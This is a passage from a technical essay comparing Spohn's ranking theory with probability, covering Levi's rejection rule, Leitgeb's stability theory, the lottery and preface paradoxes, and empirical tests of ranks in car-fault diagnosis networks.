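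So no value of ε makes ranks both match ordinary degrees of confidence and remain closed under conjunction. This counts against the translation as an account of what belief is, but it doesn't refute Goldszmidt and Pearl if they offer ranks as a useful approximation, which one can judge by its errors.

Spohn compares the possible positions to those on the relation between mind and body. Besides elimination, which was Jeffrey's choice, and reduction, which Spohn thinks the lottery paradox rules out in any simple form, there is interaction. In Levi's theory, a person distributes probabilities only over the possibilities that her full beliefs leave open, and then uses those probabilities to decide which further possibilities to reject. She rejects a possibility h if

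Q(h) − q × M(h) < 0,

where Q(h) is its probability, M(h) is the information she would gain by rejecting it, and q is her boldness, between 0 and 1. Suppose the commuter's train has been cancelled, and she gives probability 0.40 to a signal fault, 0.35 to a staff shortage and 0.25 to a flood. If rejecting any of them would be equally informative, M is 1/3 for each. With a boldness of 0.9, she rejects every cause with a probability below 0.30, and so comes to believe that there was no flood.

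Spohn prefers to develop ranking theory and probability theory separately while using the formal parallel between them. He recommends this as a method but is less sure of it as a final view, since a single theory would be more satisfying. Separation also leaves a person who has both ranks and probabilities for the same propositions without a rule for keeping the two consistent.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

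Leitgeb's stability theory supplies such a rule using ordinary probabilities. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, states it as follows. For a threshold t of at least 1/2, a proposition is stable if its probability stays above t given any evidence that has positive probability and is compatible with the proposition. The hardest test is evidence that leaves only one possibility inside the proposition and all the possibilities outside it. If every possibility has positive probability, a proposition is therefore stable at a threshold of 1/2 if each possibility in it is more probable than all the possibilities outside it together.

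With the commuter's original probabilities for rain and her train, "dry and on time" is stable because its probability of 0.54 exceeds the 0.46 for everything else. "Rainy or on time" is also stable because every possibility in it has a probability of at least 0.20, which exceeds the 0.06 for the only possibility it excludes, a dry day with a late train.

Leitgeb proposed two versions of the theory. Under the stability rule of 2013, a person believes the strongest stable proposition and whatever follows from it, so the commuter believes that the day will be dry and her train will be on time. Under the Humean thesis of 2017, the conjunction of her beliefs must be stable but need not be the strongest stable proposition, so she may believe only that it will rain or the train will be on time. Once the threshold is fixed, only the stability rule reduces belief to probability, because the Humean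 thesis leaves her a choice that her probabilities do not settle.

Stable propositions always lie one inside another, so they sort possibilities into levels, much as ranks do, but the levels depend on how finely the person divides the possibilities. Suppose the commuter also considers the results of two fair coin tosses unrelated to the weather or the train. Each of her four possibilities splits into four equal parts. The parts of the rainy possibilities have probability 0.05 each, which is less than the 0.06 for a dry day with a late train, and no proposition except the whole set remains stable. She would lose every belief about the weather and the train just by considering the coins. Ranks do not have this problem, because each part keeps the rank of the possibility it came from.

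The stability rule is attractive mainly for how it handles new evidence. Kelly and Lin had asked for a way of revising beliefs that tracks conditionalization, so that forming beliefs and then revising them gives the same result as updating the probabilities and then forming beliefs. This is the same as requiring that translating first and translating last agree. Kelly and Lin showed that, under plausible assumptions, no revision policy that obeys AGM can meet this requirement. Since a single revision of ranks obeys AGM, the disagreement over the two alarms is not merely the result of a badly chosen ε.

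Stable revision meets the demand by construction, because the person recalculates her stable beliefs from her updated probabilities. She pays for this with some odd patterns of belief. Take the three causes of the cancelled train again, with a threshold of 1/2:

| What she learns | Signal fault | Staff shortage | Flood | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Signal fault or staff shortage |
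| It was not a flood | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | Signal fault |
| It was not a staff shortage | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 | Signal fault |

At the start she already believes that it was not a flood. When she learns that this is true, she gains a new belief, which violates AGM. She also fails to reason by cases. Either piece of news would lead her to believe that the cause was a signal fault, and at least one of them must be true, because a single cause cannot be both a flood and a staff shortage. Yet before hearing either, she does not believe that it was a signal fault.

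No ranking function could produce these answers. If the signal fault is the only unsurprising cause once she has ruled out a flood, it must have a lower rank than the staff shortage. But then she could not have started out disbelieving the flood while regarding both the fault and the shortage as open.

Mierzewski proves which patterns of revision the stability rule can produce on a finite set of possibilities. His conditions don't use numerical probabilities, but they are a variant of those under which a comparison of propositions as more or less likely can come from a probability distribution. He suggests that such revisions implicitly encode part of the structure of probability. Stability theory is therefore useful to someone who already has probabilities and wants beliefs that change with them, but much less useful to Knight's manufacturer, who has no probabilities.

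## What the coarser scale loses

A rank keeps the order of magnitude of a probability and drops the rest. The loss is small in a single step, but it can grow when a conclusion depends on many possibilities, a long chain of reasoning or many pieces of evidence.

### Small chances do not add up

Suppose a machine has ten possible faults that are mutually exclusive, each with probability 0.001. At ε = 0.1, each fault has rank 3. The probability that one of them occurs is 0.01, which corresponds to rank 2, but the minimum rule gives that event rank 3. With two hundred such faults, the probability rises to 0.2, which corresponds to rank 0, but someone who uses the minimum rule still believes with firmness 3 that the machine has none of them.

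The total probability of any 1/ε exclusive events with the same positive rank is exactly one rank lower. Fewer events may be enough to lower the rank by one if their probabilities are near the top of the range for their original rank. Here two faults are enough, because their total probability of 0.002 has rank 2.

### The lottery paradox

In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, small chances add up to certainty. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has probability 0.999 of losing, so a person with a Lockean threshold of 0.99 believes that each ticket will lose. She also believes that some ticket will win, so her beliefs together are contradictory.

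Translating the probabilities one by one would give every ticket rank 3 for winning. But one of the 1,000 tickets must win, and at least one possibility must have rank 0. Since the lottery is fair, the tickets should have equal ranks, so they all get rank 0. The person therefore neither believes nor disbelieves that any particular ticket will win.

No ranking function lets a person give each ticket's win a high rank of disbelief and still believe that one ticket must win, although Go and Anderson write in the introduction to their study that this is possible. "Some ticket wins" is the disjunction of the 1,000 possible wins, so if each of them has rank 3, the disjunction has rank 3 too, and she disbelieves that some ticket will win.

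Go and Anderson call the belief that one ticket must win a conditional belief, but conditional ranks do not help either. Suppose someone believes the organisers have cancelled the draw, and gives each ticket rank 3 for winning. If she then learns that a ticket has won after all, each ticket's rank falls to 3 − 3 = 0. Raising the threshold for belief makes no difference, because beliefs based on ranks are consistent and closed at every threshold.

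So ranks avoid the paradox by leaving her without beliefs about single tickets. Some philosophers think she should have none. Konstantin Genin, in his chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's handbook, describes Lara Buchak's argument about a bus that hits a parked car at night. In one version, a blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area and a red company runs the rest. In the other, the companies run equally many buses, and an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.9 in both versions, but Buchak argues that it is rational to believe it was blue only in the second. The evidence about a lottery ticket is purely statistical, like the evidence in the first version.

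Someone who assigns ranks directly can preserve this distinction by giving "the bus was red" rank 0 in the first version and rank 1 in the second. Deriving the ranks from probabilities loses it, because at ε = 0.1 the probability of 0.1 becomes rank 1 in both versions.

Translation from probabilities to ranks also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If a person distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" from "another ticket wins", the probabilities 0.001 and 0.999 become ranks 3 and 0, and she believes that ticket 1 will lose. If she lists all 1,000 tickets separately, she has no such belief. She could keep the first two ranks and divide "another ticket wins" into 999 parts of rank 0, but then she would treat ticket 1 differently from the rest for no reason.

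Leitgeb's stability theory also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, and it gives the same result. Genin shows that the theory allows her no belief about any single ticket once all 1,000 are listed.

### The preface paradox

In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), an author is confident of every claim in her book and also confident that the book contains a mistake. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she has good reason to apologise in the preface for the remaining errors.

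At ε = 0.1, the possibility that any given claim is false has rank 2. A combination of claims with one error has rank 2, one with two errors has rank 4, and so on. The possibility that the book contains no errors can keep rank 0, whereas no possibility in the lottery can. The author therefore believes with firmness 2 that her book is free of errors, although the probability is only 0.05.

Now suppose a reliable reviewer tells her there is at least one error. She subtracts 2 from the rank of every possibility with errors. Each claim might now be the single false one, so she suspends judgment on all 300. She also believes with firmness 2 that the book contains exactly one error.

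| Proposition, given at least one error | Exact probability | Two-sided rank |
|---|---|---|
| A particular claim is true | 0.989 | 0 |
| The book contains exactly one error | 0.156 | 2 |

The reviewer has told her something that was already 95% likely and hardly changes the probability of any single claim. In ranking theory, the same news is a surprise that makes her give up every belief she expressed in the book.

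### The dispute over closure

Critics of deductive closure see no reason for the author to give up any of her beliefs, since she has excellent evidence for each claim and excellent evidence that at least one is false. If the probability threshold for belief is 0.9, she can hold all 301 beliefs.

Her beliefs still obey some logical rules after she gives up closure in this way. She believes whatever follows from any single belief, because a consequence is at least as probable as the premise it follows from. She can also combine a limited number of beliefs. The conjunction of n propositions with probability 0.99 each has a probability of at least 1 − 0.01n, so the conjunction of any ten of her claims has a probability of at least 0.9.

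Spohn finds this unacceptable. In his survey, he writes that someone who believes A and B separately, but does not believe "A and B", does not know the truth table of conjunction. He applies closure even to infinitely many beliefs, and says every attempt he has seen to weaken it has disappointed him. Kern-Isberner and colleagues acknowledge that the two paradoxes have led others to contest closure, but they keep it as "absolutely basic". In his paper on Levi, Spohn also endorses Levi's defence, which treats consistency and closure as requirements on what a person is committed to believing.

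The argument from the truth table is not decisive. The author can know that a conjunction of 300 claims is true only if every claim is true, and doubt it for exactly that reason, since any of the 300 could be wrong. Spohn's argument works if believing a proposition means taking it to be true without reserving any doubt. If belief tolerates a small risk of error, one can understand conjunction and still reject this one because the combined risk is too high. The appeal to commitment helps more with the opposite complaint, that people fail to draw conclusions they ought to draw, but the author has drawn the conclusion and rejected it.

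Others have tried to keep closure by making exceptions to the Lockean thesis. Genin reports that John Pollock let high probability justify believing a proposition unless it belongs to an inconsistent set of highly probable propositions. This rules out beliefs about lottery tickets, but Kevin Korb showed that it also rules out nearly every other belief.

Suppose a person gives probability 0.995 to the shop being shut. For each of the 1,000 tickets, the proposition that the shop is open or the ticket loses then has a probability above 0.999. If all these propositions were true and the shop were shut, every ticket would lose, which is impossible. "The shop is shut" therefore belongs to an inconsistent set of highly probable propositions, and under Pollock's rule she may not believe it. The same argument works against any belief that falls short of certainty. According to Genin, it also defeats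 similar proposals by Sharon Ryan and Igor Douven.

Ranks handle Korb's example well. If "the shop is open" has rank 2 and each ticket's winning has rank 0, she believes the shop is shut. She does not believe "the shop is open or ticket 1 loses", because it is false if the shop is shut and ticket 1 wins, and that combination has rank 0. She still believes the shop is shut because the lottery has nothing to do with it.

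The preface remains the harder case. Spohn can answer that ranks are not meant to match probabilities, and he describes keeping belief and probability apart as accepting that the lottery paradox is unsolvable. But the author then sincerely believes that her book has no errors while giving this a probability of 0.05. Goldszmidt and Pearl, who read ranks as rough probabilities, limit their defence to reasoning with few steps, so on their reading ranks are unsuitable for a conjunction of 300 claims.

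### Doubt does not build up along a chain

Doubts can also build up when one conclusion leads to the next. Darwiche and Goldszmidt analyse a chain of true-or-false variables, each depending only on the one before. The next variable is true with probability 0.8 if the current one is true and 0.2 if it is false. Someone observes that the first variable is true and asks about the later ones.

At ε = 0.2, a mismatch between neighbours has rank 1. The table compares the exact probabilities with the firmness that they would justify and the firmness that results from reasoning with ranks throughout:

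| Links from the observation | Exact probability of "true" | Firmness, translating last | Firmness, translating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0 | 1 |

The probability approaches 0.5, which means that a distant observation carries almost no information. The firmness remains 1 however long the chain is.

The reason is the same as with the ten faults. After four links, the last variable can be false because of a mismatch at any one of them. Each of these four routes has probability 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 0.10, and together they have probability 0.41. Routes with three mismatches add another 0.03. Probability theory sums all the routes, while the minimum rule keeps only the rank of the least surprising one, which is 1 because it has a single mismatch.

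More reliable links make the error less harmful. Suppose each mismatch has probability 0.01, which is rank 2 at ε = 0.1. Reasoning with ranks gives firmness 2 however many links there are. The exact probabilities justify firmness 2 after one link, firmness 1 after two to eleven links, and no belief from the twelfth onwards. So the person is right to hold the belief for up to eleven links, though she holds it too firmly from the second onwards. If each mismatch has probability 0.001, the belief is justified for up to 111 links.

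### Evidence makes beliefs jump and then stop

Darwiche and Goldszmidt also examine a fork, in which one cause has many possible effects. Each effect occurs with probability 0.8 if the cause is present and 0.2 if it is absent. Someone observes several effects and asks whether another will occur. The observations are relevant to the answer only because they make the cause more credible.

In the version with ranks, the cause starts at rank 5. An effect that fails to occur when the cause is present has rank 1, and so does an effect that occurs when the cause is absent. After i effects, the cause still has rank 5, while its absence has rank i because it requires i coincidences. The two-sided rank of the cause is therefore i − 5. The rank of the next effect is

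κ(effect) = min{κ(cause), κ(no cause) + 1},

and the rank of its failing to occur is

κ(no effect) = min{κ(cause) + 1, κ(no cause)}.

With up to four observations, the person disbelieves that the next effect will occur. With five she has no opinion, and with six or more she believes with firmness 1 that it will. Darwiche and Goldszmidt write that the neutral point is at six observations, but their equations put it at five.

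Their comparison with probabilities has another flaw. They give the cause an initial probability of 0.04, which has rank 2 at ε = 0.2, whereas rank 5 would require a probability of at most 0.00032. The table therefore includes both starting ranks. Each cell gives the value for the cause, then the value for the next effect.

| Effects observed | Exact probabilities, starting at 0.04 | Two-sided ranks, starting at rank 2 | Two-sided ranks, starting at rank 5 |
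|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 / 0.22 | −2 / −1 | −5 / −1 |
| 1 | 0.14 / 0.29 | −1 / −1 | −4 / −1 |
| 2 | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0 / 0 | −3 / −1 |
| 3 | 0.73 / 0.64 | 1 / 1 | −2 / −1 |
| 4 | 0.91 / 0.75 | 2 / 1 | −1 / −1 |
| 5 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

With the correct starting rank, the ranking is neutral after two effects, which is also when the exact probabilities are closest to the middle. Much of the apparent disagreement in the original example comes from the different starting points.

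The ceiling on the next effect is correct, because even someone certain of the cause should give the next effect a probability of only 0.8. Ranks lose the gradual approach to that ceiling. The probability of the next effect rises with every observation, whereas its two-sided rank takes only three values and then stops changing. Darwiche and Goldszmidt saw a possible benefit in this. Once the person believes in the cause, further effects no longer change the rank of the next one, so a computer might be able to ignore them and reach conclusions faster.

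The two-sided rank of the cause has no upper limit, but it rises too fast. Each effect multiplies the odds in favour of the cause by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while one rank stands for a factor of 5. Starting from rank 2, the person believes in the cause one rank too firmly after three effects and two ranks too firmly after eight.

### The middle of the scale disappears

Every probability strictly between ε and 1 − ε becomes a two-sided rank of 0. Darwiche and Goldszmidt point out that if all the probabilities in a problem lie between 0.05 and 0.95, a small ε gives them all rank 0. At ε = 0.02, for example, a person counts as having no opinion about rain whether they give it a probability of 0.05 or 0.95.

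Evidence can also be lost, as with the repeated alarms at a very small ε. If ten independent witnesses, each right with probability 0.8, all report a fault, their reports raise even odds of a fault to more than a million to one. At ε = 0.1 the reports leave her without an opinion, while at ε = 0.2 she would believe in the fault with firmness 10.

Ranks also don't distinguish a coin that she knows to be fair from a coin of unknown bias, just as they didn't distinguish the fair coin from the unfamiliar wine. Intervals of probability do distinguish such cases, as do sets of probabilities, which contain every probability function that a person considers reasonable. For the fair coin, all of these functions give heads probability 0.5. For the other coin, they might give it any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The difference grows in relative terms over several tosses. The probability of three heads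 in a row is 0.125 for the fair coin, but ranges from 0.001 to 0.729 for the other.

This precision about ignorance can prevent a person from learning from evidence. Suppose she knows nothing about whether a machine has a fault, so her set includes every probability of a fault strictly between 0 and 1. An alarm sounds that is 90 times as probable with a fault as without one. Every probability in the set rises, but some started so close to 0 that they remain close to 0. The set still covers the whole range, and no finite number of alarms will narrow it. With ranks, she would start with rank 0 for both "fault" and "no fault". If a false alarm has rank 2, a single alarm leads her to believe in the fault with firmness 2.

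Sets of probabilities do not solve the problem of plain belief either. Suppose a person believes whatever every function in her set gives a probability of at least 0.9. If the set contains just one function, this rule is the Lockean thesis and has the same failure of closure.

Ranks can distinguish the two coins if the possibilities also specify each coin's chance of landing heads. The person then firmly believes that the first coin's chance is 0.5 and has no opinion about the second coin's chance. Gilbert Harman treats belief in general in a similar way. Genin explains that, for Harman, someone with a ticket in a large lottery fully believes that it is objectively unlikely to win, rather than partly believing that it will lose. Keith Frankish objects that single events, such as rain tomorrow, have no objective probabilities, though Genin notes that philosophers have not settled this. Specifying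 chances also brings numerical probabilities back into ranking theory, as part of what the person believes.

A single rank can also hide how much evidence supports a belief, as in an example from Julia Staffel that Genin also discusses. A person will draw two million marbles from a jar of red and black ones. In one case, she has drawn 20, of which 19 were black, and gives probability 0.95 to the last marble being black. In the other, she has drawn a million, of which 900,000 were black, and gives it probability 0.9. The second probability is lower, but further draws would change it much less. At ε = 0.1, both beliefs have firmness 1, so the rank shows neither the difference in probability nor the difference in evidence. To represent the difference in evidence, she would need to rank hypotheses about the proportion of black marbles in the jar.

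### When the error reaches a whole rank

These errors are predictable once one has chosen ε. Two probabilities that differ by a factor of 1/ε or more always have different ranks, while closer ones may share a rank. If most of the probabilities that matter lie between ε and 1 − ε, ranks will give almost no information about them.

For a conclusion that can fail in several ways, what matters is how many ways there are. If there are n of them, each with rank k or higher, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most n × εᵏ. Belief requires this probability to be no greater than ε, which is guaranteed as long as

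n ≤ (1/ε)ᵏ⁻¹.

| Rank of each way to fail | Safe number at ε = 0.1 | Safe number at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 125 |

The same limit applies to exclusive faults, claims in a book and links in a chain. Each of the book's 300 claims has rank 2 for being false, and the limit at that rank is 10, so the book far exceeds it. In the chain with links of 0.8, each mismatch has rank 1, so the belief is safe for only one link, and the exact calculation shows that it fails at the second. With mismatches of probability 0.01, the limit is ten links, close to the eleven found above. Within the limit the belief is safe, but its firmness can still be one rank too high. This can happen with only two ways to fail, and it always happens with 1/ε exclusive ways of equal rank.

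Comparing two explanations requires a different test, because each one's probability is a product of several others. Translating each of those probabilities into a rank can hide a factor of almost 1/ε, or almost 10 when ε = 0.1. If the lower-ranked explanation is a product of m probabilities, its total rank must be lower by at least m to guarantee that it is more probable. With three probabilities, a difference of three ranks is therefore enough. A difference of one or two may still favor the more probable explanation, but confirming this requires checking the original probabilities.

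## Tests of ranks against probabilities in fault diagnosis

Worked examples show how large the errors of ranks can be, but not how often those errors lead to a wrong answer in practice. Two teams studied this in 1994 with programs that work out why a car will not start. Both began with a belief network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, such as from a dead battery to dark headlights. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. A program uses these tables and a mechanic's observations to calculate the probability of each fault.

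Both teams translated the probabilities in the network into ranks and ran the result on CNETS, a program that applies the laws of ranks. They then compared its answers with the exact probabilities from the original network.

### Finding the true fault

The network that Henrion and colleagues used contains nine faults, including an empty tank, a bad battery and a loose fan belt. Three catch-all causes cover any other reason why the engine might not start, the engine might not turn over or the charging system might fail. A mechanic can make ten observations, which range in cost from trying to start the engine to checking the alternator.

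The researchers built their test cases from the network. For each of the twelve causes, they took the most probable result of every observation. They then removed these results one by one, starting with the most expensive, until only the failure to start was left. Four of the causes, such as the loose fan belt, are also among the ten observations, so the researchers left out the observation that would have directly revealed the cause. This produced nine cases for each of these four causes and ten for each of the other eight, or 116 in all.

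Each method's score was the probability it gave to the true fault. Ranks do not supply such a probability, so the researchers divided a probability of 1 equally among the faults with the lowest rank, which they called the plausible set. For example, if the battery, alternator and fan belt share the lowest rank and the battery is the true fault, the rank method scores 1/3. It scores 0 if the true fault is outside the set.

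The plausible set shrank from an average of 7 faults, when the only finding was that the car would not start, to 1.21 with ten findings. The average score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.47 and was nearly the same for both methods throughout.

With ten findings, the ranks usually singled out one fault, so a score of 0.47 means they often singled out the wrong one. The exact probabilities did no better, because the network cannot distinguish some kinds of fault. When two causes produce the same findings, both methods favor the more common one, but the test included rare causes about as often as common ones.

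### More common faults

The faults in the original network are rare, with an average prior probability (before any observation) of 0.00036. To see whether ranks also work for more common faults, Henrion and colleagues multiplied the prior odds of every fault by up to 1,000. The table also gives the rank of the most common fault at ε = 0.1, the value they used.

| Average prior | Largest prior | Rank of the most common fault | Ranks compared with probabilities |
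|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00036 | 0.001 | 2 | About as good |
| 0.0036 | 0.010 | 2 | About as good |
| 0.018 | 0.048 | 1 | About as good |
| 0.034 | 0.091 | 1 | About as good |
| 0.089 | 0.231 | 0 | Much worse |
| 0.214 | 0.500 | 0 | Much worse |

The researchers concluded that ranks are reliable for average priors up to about 0.03. They tested nothing between 0.034 and 0.089, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range. They thought ranks would suit most machines and electronic devices, and perhaps areas of medicine where each disease has a prior below 1%.

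In the table, ranks did worse once the largest prior exceeded ε. This suggests that the decline occurred because the most common faults then had rank 0 from the start. Suppose the findings clearly show that the starter is bad but are irrelevant to the fuel pump, which has a 0.23 probability of being bad. The exact calculation gives the starter a probability close to 1. But "the starter is bad" and "the fuel pump is bad" both have rank 0, so both are in the plausible set and the rank method scores only 1/2.

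Part of the decline may therefore come from the scoring. In this example, the ranks distinguish the two faults, because "the starter is fine" has a positive rank and "the fuel pump is fine" has rank 0, but the plausible set does not reflect this difference. Someone with these ranks believes that the starter is bad and has no opinion about the pump, which is a sensible conclusion. If this explanation is right, the largest prior matters more than the average, and the boundary depends on ε.

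### A score that rewards overconfidence

The score can also overstate how well ranks perform. Suppose that, among cars with certain findings, the battery is the only fault in 70% and the alternator is the only fault in the rest. A program that reports these probabilities correctly scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A program that always names the battery scores 0.70 on average, although it is overconfident.

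This may explain why ranks scored slightly higher than probabilities for intermediate numbers of findings, although the difference was not statistically significant. Henrion and colleagues did not expect this result because they had derived the ranks from the probabilities, so they thought ranks could not do better on average. But ranks discard every fault outside the plausible set, and this score can reward a method for doing so. Equal scores therefore show that ranks were about as good at picking out the true fault, but not that they conveyed the remaining uncertainty as well.

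### Putting the faults in order

Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared how the two methods ordered the faults, an order a mechanic can use to decide what to check first. They used a similar car network and considered six faults. In every run the car would not start, and the runs covered all eight combinations of three further observations: whether the fuel gauge read empty, whether the lights worked and whether the engine turned over.

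At ε = 0.2, the two orders agreed in all eight runs, provided ties between ranks were broken the right way. But the ties lost information. For instance, the fuel pump, the alternator and the battery shared the lowest rank when the lights were dead, the gauge did not read empty and the engine turned over. The probabilities put the fuel pump first, then the alternator, then the battery.

At ε = 0.02, the ranks put the wrong fault first in three runs. The gauge read empty in all three, and an empty tank was the most probable fault:

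| Lights | Engine turns over | Order by ranks at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Yes | Fuel pump, then empty tank |
| Work | No | Fuel pump, then empty tank, starter and spark plugs tied |
| Dead | Yes | Fuel pump, then alternator and battery tied, then empty tank |

Darwiche and Goldszmidt describe all three as a swap between the two most likely faults, but in the last run the tank fell to fourth place. They traced the errors to the table for whether the engine starts. At ε = 0.02, four rows of this table give rank 0 to both starting and not starting, so they carry no information about which will happen, whereas at ε = 0.2 every row favors one or the other.

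The two methods differed more in what they implied about each fault. Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared the final ranks at ε = 0.02 with ranks translated from the exact final probabilities. In 11 of the 48 combinations of run and fault, the two methods disagreed on whether to believe that the part was faulty, believe that it was fine or have no opinion. In the three runs in the table, reasoning with ranks led to the belief that the tank was not empty, even though an empty tank was the most probable fault. Ranks can give a useful order of inspection at a well-chosen ε, but a mechanic should be wary of treating the resulting beliefs as settled.

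### Choosing ε in practice

Ranks match probabilities exactly only as ε approaches zero, yet both teams got better results with larger values. Henrion and colleagues tried five values on 72 cases. The scores were lower at 0.01 and 0.001 than at 0.1 and 0.2, which gave identical scores. A larger ε makes finer distinctions among rare faults, as the ranks for the least and most common faults in the original network show:

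| ε | Rank of a fault with prior 0.00001 | Rank of a fault with prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

Henrion and colleagues left open whether the best value of ε would differ in another domain. Giang and Shenoy (1999), in *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions*, objected that the two experiments had not settled how small ε should be. They also showed that a value that worked well for the car can reverse the order of two propositions. If four possibilities have probabilities 0.5185, 0.2308, 0.1538 and 0.0969, their ranks at ε = 0.2 are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The last two together are more probable than the second (0.2507 against 0.2308), but their disjunction has rank 1 and the second has rank 0.

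Giang and Shenoy proposed a translation that does not use ε. Their method lists the possibilities from most to least probable, assigns rank 0 to the first, and raises the rank by one after any possibility that is more probable than all the later ones together. In the example, this happens after the first and third possibilities, so the ranks are 0, 1, 1 and 2. With this method, a more probable proposition never has a higher rank than a less probable one.

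This solves the problem of order, but the ranks now depend on how finely one divides the possibilities, because the test for raising the rank is the one that defines stable propositions in Leitgeb's theory at a threshold of 1/2. The ranks also never skip a number, so the distances between them no longer show how much less probable one possibility is than another. And someone who does not have all the probabilities cannot use the method.

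### One small domain

Both experiments concern a car that will not start. Henrion and colleagues point out that their network is simple, with few loops and short chains, so errors have little chance to build up. Their cases also contain only the most typical findings for each fault, so they do not test how well ranks work when an observation is misleading. The researchers call for similar experiments on many other kinds of network.

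No one seems to have published a replication of either experiment. The two results are not fully independent, because both teams used CNETS and later wrote a joint workshop paper on the same subject. Renooij, Parsons and Pardieck (2003), in *Using Kappas as Indicators of Strength in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, cite both car experiments as evidence that ranks can work well when ε is not infinitesimal, but add no test of their own.

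### Rough probabilities also work

A numerical network may not need precise probabilities, and if it doesn't, the car experiments give less reason to prefer ranks. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) added random errors to the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, and found that even large errors reduced performance only modestly.

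*Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision in Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, describes the errors. At the lowest of three levels, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by 10, which turns a probability of 0.8 into about 0.98 or 0.29. At the two higher levels, the factors were 100 and 1,000. For small probabilities, a tenfold change shifts the rank by one at ε = 0.1, so the numerical networks tolerated errors at least as large as those from rounding a probability to a rank.

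The companion paper gives two reasons for this. First, with enough evidence, the exact probability of a disease is often close to 0 or 1, where errors in the inputs barely change it. Second, the researchers scored a network by the average probability it gave to the correct diagnosis, so errors that raise this probability cancel out errors that lower it by the same amount. The researchers acknowledge that this method can give a higher score to a network that departs from the correct probabilities, a weakness that also affects the car experiment.

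Later researchers, using other measures and networks, found less tolerance for imprecise probabilities. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested three networks for diagnosing faults in airplanes and found that some were more sensitive than people had believed. Onisko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, counted how often the most probable diagnosis was correct for real patients. In their main network, which diagnoses liver disorders, small random errors in the probabilities had little effect on accuracy, but larger ones clearly reduced it.

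Onisko and Druzdzel also rounded all 2,139 probabilities in this network to coarser scales. In one version they kept the zeros that rounding produced, and in another they replaced them with a small positive number:

| Scale | Correct diagnoses, zeros kept | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 0.01 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
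| 0 and 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Most of the harm came from treating unlikely events as impossible, since no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. Ranks avoid this mistake by giving such events a high but finite rank. But the table shows that a numerical network can avoid it just as easily. Even with every probability close to 0 or 1, the network kept about four-fifths of its original accuracy.

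Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues took their results as support for ranks, because the results helped to explain why ranks had done so well in diagnosing the car. The same results also weaken the case for switching to ranks. Someone who can say only that a fault is roughly a one-in-a-thousand event can enter 0.001 in an ordinary network, which will then add up small chances correctly.

### Getting ranks from experts

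Experts may also find ranks easier to provide than probabilities. Darwiche and Goldszmidt write that this seems true because an expert can state if-then rules with different strengths and can express ignorance by calling both an event and its negation possible. They add that small changes in an expert's judgment will rarely change a rank. Henrion and colleagues also expected ranks to be significantly easier to obtain, but said that practical methods for doing so had yet to be developed.

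Neither car experiment tested whether ranks are easier to assess than probabilities. The researchers calculated the ranks from probabilities they already had, so the results show how much information the translation loses but not how good an expert's own ranks would be. An expert who misjudges how surprising a fault is could make much larger errors than the translation does. Renooij and colleagues nonetheless state as fact that ranks are easier to assess, citing Darwiche and Goldszmidt's paper and an earlier thesis by Darwiche.

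Ranks also do not reduce the number of judgments an expert has to make. If an effect has five possible causes, each present or absent, a full table has 32 rows whether it contains ranks or probabilities. The expert must also decide which variables to include and where to draw the arrows. Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) found in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* that mistakes in these choices can seriously reduce the accuracy of medical diagnosis.

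Assigning ranks by hand is easiest when the parts are alike and rarely fail. *RankPL* (Rienstra 2017), which describes a programming language based on ranking theory, gives the example of a circuit with five gates that counts how many of its three inputs are on. A working gate has rank 0 and a faulty one has rank 1, and a faulty gate may give either output. With one input on, the circuit gives a count of two. A fault in one particular gate can explain this, but if that gate is working, at least two others must be faulty. The program therefore concludes with firmness 1 that this gate is faulty.

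The engineer only had to judge that a faulty gate is surprising. Rienstra did not compare the result with probabilities. If each gate fails independently with probability 0.001 and a faulty gate is equally likely to give either output, the probability that the suspected gate is faulty is above 0.998. Ranks give the right answer here, but almost any small failure probability would also give it if the engineer used the same one for all five gates.

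Even where experts find ranks easier, a program can calculate with probabilities. Henrion and colleagues tried this on 72 of their car cases. They translated the fault probabilities into ranks, replaced each rank k with the probability 0.01ᵏ and ran an ordinary numerical program. The results were very similar to those from CNETS, and the plausible faults were at least ten times as probable as any others.

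## Reasoning from rules that have exceptions

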